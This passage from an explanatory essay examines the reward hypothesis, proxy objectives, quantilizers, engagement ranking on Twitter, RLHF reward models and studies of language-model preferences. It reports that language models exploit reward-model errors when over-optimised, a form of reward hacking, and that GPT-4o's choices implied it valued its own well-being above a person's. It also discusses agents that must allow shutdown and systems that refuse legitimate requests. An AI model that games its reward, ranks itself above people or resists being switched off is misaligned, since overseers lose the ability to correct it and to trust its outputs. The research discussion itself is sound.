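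*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact conditions for the hypothesis to hold. If a person's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, we can always find a reward that represents them, provided the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markovian reward requires a fifth axiom. When the same event is added before two possible futures, the difference in value between them must stay the same or shrink by a factor that depends only on the event. The watering task breaks this axiom because watering in the morning reverses which evening is better.

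Goals with limits can also violate the older axioms. Suppose an official wants as much pleasure as possible, provided that expected freedom is at least 5. She prefers A, with pleasure 3 and freedom 5, to B, with pleasure 10 and freedom 1, because B breaks the limit. Replace each option with a coin toss between it and C, which has pleasure 0 and freedom 9. The toss with A has an expected pleasure of 1.5 and an expected freedom of 7, and the toss with B has an expected 5 of each. Both tosses respect the limit, so she now prefers the one with B. This violates the independence axiom, which requires that mixing both options with the same chance of C leave her preference unchanged.

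Someone who believes the reward hypothesis can reply that the official's preferences are irrational, while someone who doubts it can say that her goal is sensible and the axiom is too strict. Decision theorists were having this argument long before anyone applied it to robots, and the mathematics of rewards won't settle it.

Engineers can use alternatives to Markovian rewards, but these have drawbacks too. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying a goal and concludes that none can express everything the others can and is also easy to optimise with current techniques.

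### Updating the goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies for missing attributes. One is to make the robot hold every missing attribute at its present level. From (2, 2, 6, 6), the recommendation system could then raise revenue and engagement only until the spare resources ran out, at a total of 19.5. This prevents a loss but also keeps the system from reaching the best total, 20.

The other remedy is for the person to keep changing the proxy. This doesn't work with every robot, since some could wreck the site's diversity for a trivial gain in revenue before she had time to react. Against the worst possible robot, her safest policy is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot takes only what it needs from the missing attributes and changes the world slowly enough for her to keep up. She should then give it whichever attributes currently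 add the most utility per unit of resources. On the recommendation site, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then she should stop.

If we combine the two remedies, the robot always reaches the best state, at least when returns diminish in the usual way. In each round it may change only the attribute that adds the most utility per unit of resources and the one that adds the least, while everything else stays fixed. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6):

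1. It changes revenue and diversity, which both go to 5.5. The total is 19.0.
2. It changes engagement and well-being, which both go to 4.5. The total is 19.9.
3. It evens out revenue and engagement at 5 each. The total is 19.95.
4. It evens out diversity and well-being at 5 each. The total is 20.

Neth objects that this requires us to measure every attribute, and how much each one matters, at every stage. If we could do that, we would hardly need a proxy. It is also unclear how a robot could hold constant something that nobody can measure. These objections are a good reason not to rely on the guarantee, but they weaken the general idea less. A manager who noticed that the site had become monotonous and added a crude measure of diversity to the goal would probably do better than one who never changed it.

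Neth also rejects the suggestion that an agent need only obey the axioms of decision theory. An agent with consistent preferences maximises some utility function, but that function may be terrible.

### Stopping short of the maximum

A less demanding plan, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to start with the best proxy we have, stop as soon as things get worse, and then look for a better one. For this we only need to know whether true utility is going up or down. On the recommendation site, we would stop soon after (5, 5, 5, 5). Even that can be hard to know, because the harm may show up years later, or things may get worse for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster. The plan also requires the agent to let us switch it off.

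Cross and colleagues suggest building agents that don't maximise. Their example is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from some top-scoring share of the available actions instead of taking the one with the highest score. Suppose there are 1,000 possible plans, and the proxy gives its highest score to one that would be a disaster, like the spike at the worst possible state. A maximiser is certain to choose that plan, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent has a 1 in 100 chance of choosing it.

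An agent that picks at random from the top tenth of plans is at most ten times as likely to choose any given plan as one that picks at random from all of them. This is reassuring only if very few of the plans are dangerous. The risk also builds up over repeated choices. An agent that takes a 1 in 100 chance of disaster a hundred times has about a 63 percent chance of at least one disaster. Choosing from a larger share of the plans lowers the risk but also lowers the expected score. A hedonist who was certain that pleasure is the only good, and that the agent could measure it, would consider the lost score a waste. Someone less certain might accept a lower score to guard against having chosen the wrong goal.

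## Trained AI systems and the single reward

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation site was hypothetical, but Twitter has used a real recommendation algorithm. In April 2023, it ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would retweet a post, reply to it or spend two minutes on it. Companies similarly train chatbots to write replies that people rate highly. These systems can show what happens when a machine pursues one number, but they can't be used to test hedonism because nobody designed them to maximise pleasure.

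### Ranking by engagement

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user. For comparison, the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

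| Measure | Algorithm's tweets compared with newest tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

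Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. But users wanted its tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and wanted its political tweets less. Its tweets made readers happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, so we can't tell from these figures whether it raised or lowered pleasure overall.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different ranking. They gave each tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty. These tweets were happier, less angry and less partisan than the ones the algorithm chose, but they were less partisan almost entirely because fewer came from the other political side. The new list contained less abuse of the user's own side than the algorithm's list did, and about as much abuse of her opponents.

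This alternative also ranked tweets by a single number, but it did better on most measures. This suggests that much of the trouble with engagement came from what Twitter measured rather than from its use of a single score.

A second criterion did help, though. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, the list had much less hostile content and no longer gave readers extra tweets from their own side. This is a lexical rule that puts the user's wishes first, and it works here because ties are so common.

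The simulation could choose only from about twenty tweets, half of which the algorithm had already picked, so a platform with millions to choose from might get different results. The users were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

Engagement may not have been the only thing the algorithm optimised for either. A preprint of the study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), lists the accounts that gained most from the algorithm. Elon Musk, who owned Twitter, gained 1,236 appearances and the next account gained 144, so the algorithm may have favoured him for a reason other than engagement. A separate study, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, found that the algorithm reduced the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88 percent. But when tweets were sorted into twelve groups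 by their rate of likes, the boost peaked in the fifth group, so the algorithm did not just promote whatever was most popular.

### From many standards to one score

A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, learns to write by predicting text. To make it useful, companies commonly add a second stage of training:

1. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one.
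2. A second system, the *reward model*, learns to give each reply a score, so that the replies people pick tend to score higher.
3. The company trains the language model to write replies with high scores.

The second step usually models the probability that people pick reply A over reply B as 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), where *r* is a reply's score. People should pick A about 73 percent of the time if it scores one point more than B, and about 88 percent of the time if it scores two points more.

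The rater may care about accuracy, kindness, safety and brevity, but she records only which reply she prefers. Suppose a patient asks about a frightening diagnosis, and raters choose a frank reply over a gentle one 60 percent of the time. The frank reply then scores about 0.4 points more, whether the raters disagree with each other or each rater is unsure and picks it six times out of ten. A system that maximises these scores will be frank with everyone.

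In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single score lets a good result on one standard hide a serious failure on another. For example, a security expert may ask for code that finds weaknesses in software. A system that trades helpfulness against safety may refuse a legitimate request or hand over something dangerous. It should first ask whether the expert has permission.

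Their argument applies mainly to weighted sums. A reward model evaluates the whole reply and need not add up separate scores, so it could learn to score every dangerous reply very low, however helpful the reply is. Whether it does depends on which replies the raters picked.

Bao and colleagues also tried 91 difficult prompts on four language models. Only 13.7 percent of the 364 replies dealt properly with the conflict, disagreement or missing information in the prompt, or 27.2 percent if we include partial successes. The researchers didn't compare the models with any that had learned from several rewards, so we can't tell whether training on a single reward caused the poor results.

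### Too much optimisation

A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model can exploit its mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much this matters. Asking people to judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on pairs of replies labelled by the gold model, then optimised replies for the proxies' scores.

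The simplest way to optimise is to generate *n* replies and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. As *n* grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score closely follows the formula

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen replies have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. (For this method, *d*² is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.)

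Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gold score then peaks at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 replies. If we pick the best of 60,000 instead, the gold score falls to about 1.16, even though the proxy score is higher. Gao and colleagues chose their formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Random errors in the proxy don't fully explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus unrelated noise, and the gold score and the noise follow bell curves of equal width. A reply that scores 4 points above average on the proxy can then be expected to score about 2 points above average on the gold score, so higher proxy scores still go with higher gold scores. For the gold score to fall, the proxy must also go wrong in some other way, for example by overrating certain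 unusual replies.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both helped. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured the effect of comparisons in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this held exactly, doubling the gain would mean raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million.

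The plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but under either formula each extra comparison soon adds very little. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to change a third of the labels. They recommend letting a system move further from its original behaviour only as the logarithm of the number of comparisons grows, a more exact version of Neth's advice to stop before things get worse.

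In both studies, the gold standard is a single number. Over-optimisation therefore happens even when one score captures everything that matters and the proxy leaves out no attribute, as long as the proxy learns that score imperfectly. No people judged the over-optimised replies, so the studies don't show how people would judge them.

### Keeping rewards apart

A designer can give the agent a vector of rewards instead of a single reward. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) uses a utility function to combine the entries, and the designer can choose that function after training.

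One example is a mining company that could make more money by taking a risk, but might then break its contracts. Nobody knows how much a broken contract would harm the company's reputation. An agent can learn the best plan for each of several estimates of that harm, and the managers can then choose among the plans. They still have to weigh money against reputation, but they can do it when they see what each plan involves.

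The designer must also decide whether to average the rewards over many days before applying the utility function, or to apply it to each day separately. If utility is pleasure times freedom, an agent that alternates between days with only pleasure and days with only freedom scores well if the rewards are averaged first, but zero if each day is scored separately. Averaging first suits someone who wants balance over a lifetime, and scoring each day suits someone who wants it every day.

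Vamplew and colleagues also suggest a utility function that falls once a total passes some target, so that the agent has no reason to gather more than it needs. This function has one input and one output, so a designer who knows where the agent should stop can build that limit into a single number.

Vamplew and colleagues describe a framework but don't test it, so their paper doesn't show whether separate rewards lead to better behaviour. The tie-breaking rule for tweets is some evidence that they can. But separate rewards can still be measured badly. If raters can't spot a false medical claim, a reward for honesty alone will be as wrong about the claim as a combined score.

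### Whether language models have utility functions

Training on one reward doesn't guarantee that a system will end up with one consistent set of preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked the models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the outcomes to cancel out any preference for the letter A.

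They then fitted a utility function that allows for inconsistent answers. Each outcome has an average utility and a variance, and the chance of choosing one outcome over another depends on the gap between their averages and on their variances. For example, if the gap is 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84 percent of the time.

This worked better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a circular ranking. Larger models also came closer to ranking gambles by expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

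Some of the implied values were disturbing. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that the model's own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's.

These exchange rates can be enormous even when a model only slightly prefers one country to another. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the utility of saving *N* lives in a country is *a* log *N* + *b*, with *a* and *b* fitted to the model's answers. If *a* is the same for two countries, an exchange rate of ten to one means that their *b*s differ by 2.3 times *a*. If a model's answers depend little on the number of lives, *a* is small, so a small difference between the *b*s produces a large exchange rate.

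### Wording, ties and small improvements

Forcing a model to answer A or B also makes it look as though it can compare everything. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked models about lives in the same countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, some countries ranked above others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. On a five-point scale with a neutral answer, the scores were much more even. Models may use the neutral answer to avoid an awkward question, but the forced choice may equally have produced the ranking.

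The language and wording of a prompt also affect models' choices, but the size of the effect varies a great deal with the task. *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) studied how much money language models would accept to inconvenience a user. Switching from English to another language nearly always raised the amount, sometimes by up to a hundred times. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) found that rewording a prompt changed models' decisions in concrete scenarios by only about 2.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for their answers to a questionnaire about values.

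Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested models with something close to the small-improvement argument. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and had the models choose between every version and 30 other outcomes. If a model has a stable utility function, making an outcome more attractive should never make the model choose it less often.

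On average, only 59.5 percent of the series passed this test, even though the models ranked the versions correctly 97 percent of the time when comparing them directly. Larger models didn't reliably do better, as GPT-5.4 scored lower than its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its score from 41 to 59 percent.

The test is strict, because one slight dip in seven versions counts as a failure, even though most series rose overall. It can also be too lenient, because a model that chooses the outcome equally often in all seven versions passes. The highest scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, had a notably flat average curve.

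Failing the test does not necessarily show confusion. The graduate who swapped careers twice would fail too, although her values may contain no contradiction. The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where people disagree most and where we might expect to find incomparable options. To distinguish incomparable options from careless answers, researchers would have to let the models decline to choose.

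### Rankings that don't motivate

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly. They first fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted 94 percent of further choices. They then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer.

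The models' work for a highly ranked outcome beat their work for a low-ranked one 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They could have done better, since urging them to try hard produced the better piece 77 percent of the time. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the money would go to something harmful.

The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed. But these results make it much less likely that a fitted utility function is a goal that a model pursues in everything it does. The function may only summarise how the model answers one kind of question.

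A model with a perfectly stable utility function could still have many values, since a function can have any number of inputs. *Value Entanglement* (2026) bears more directly on whether a model has one value or several. It reports that some models mix up different kinds of goodness, so that their ratings of how moral something is rise and fall with their ratings of, for example, how grammatical it is. When the researchers had 11 of these models reason step by step before answering, the correlation was no longer significant in any of them. The models seem able to tell the two kinds of goodness apart, but don't always do so when they answer without reasoning first.

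### What alignment researchers assume

*Alignment* research tries to make AI systems act on human values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers in the field take those values to be. They started from four influential papers, found 576 later papers that cited them, and kept 94 that were widely cited and about values. Two annotators read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

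| Finding | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Does not define or describe values | 79% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses preferences to stand for values | 82% |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% |
| Names no particular group whose values to follow | 91% |

The annotators agreed only 54 percent of the time on whether a paper assumed a single value or several, so any count of monist and pluralist papers from this study would be unreliable. Many of the papers may not take a side. Three of the four starting papers mention human preferences or human feedback in their titles, so it is unsurprising that most papers citing them rely on preferences.

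Smart and colleagues conclude that anyone who trains AI systems by optimising preferences is committed to monism. This doesn't follow, because an engineer who uses a single reward doesn't have to believe that freedom, friendship and knowledge are good for the same reason.

Their complaint that researchers seldom say whose values they mean is stronger. When raters disagree, training on a single score gives some people's preferences more influence than others', even if nobody at the company decided this.
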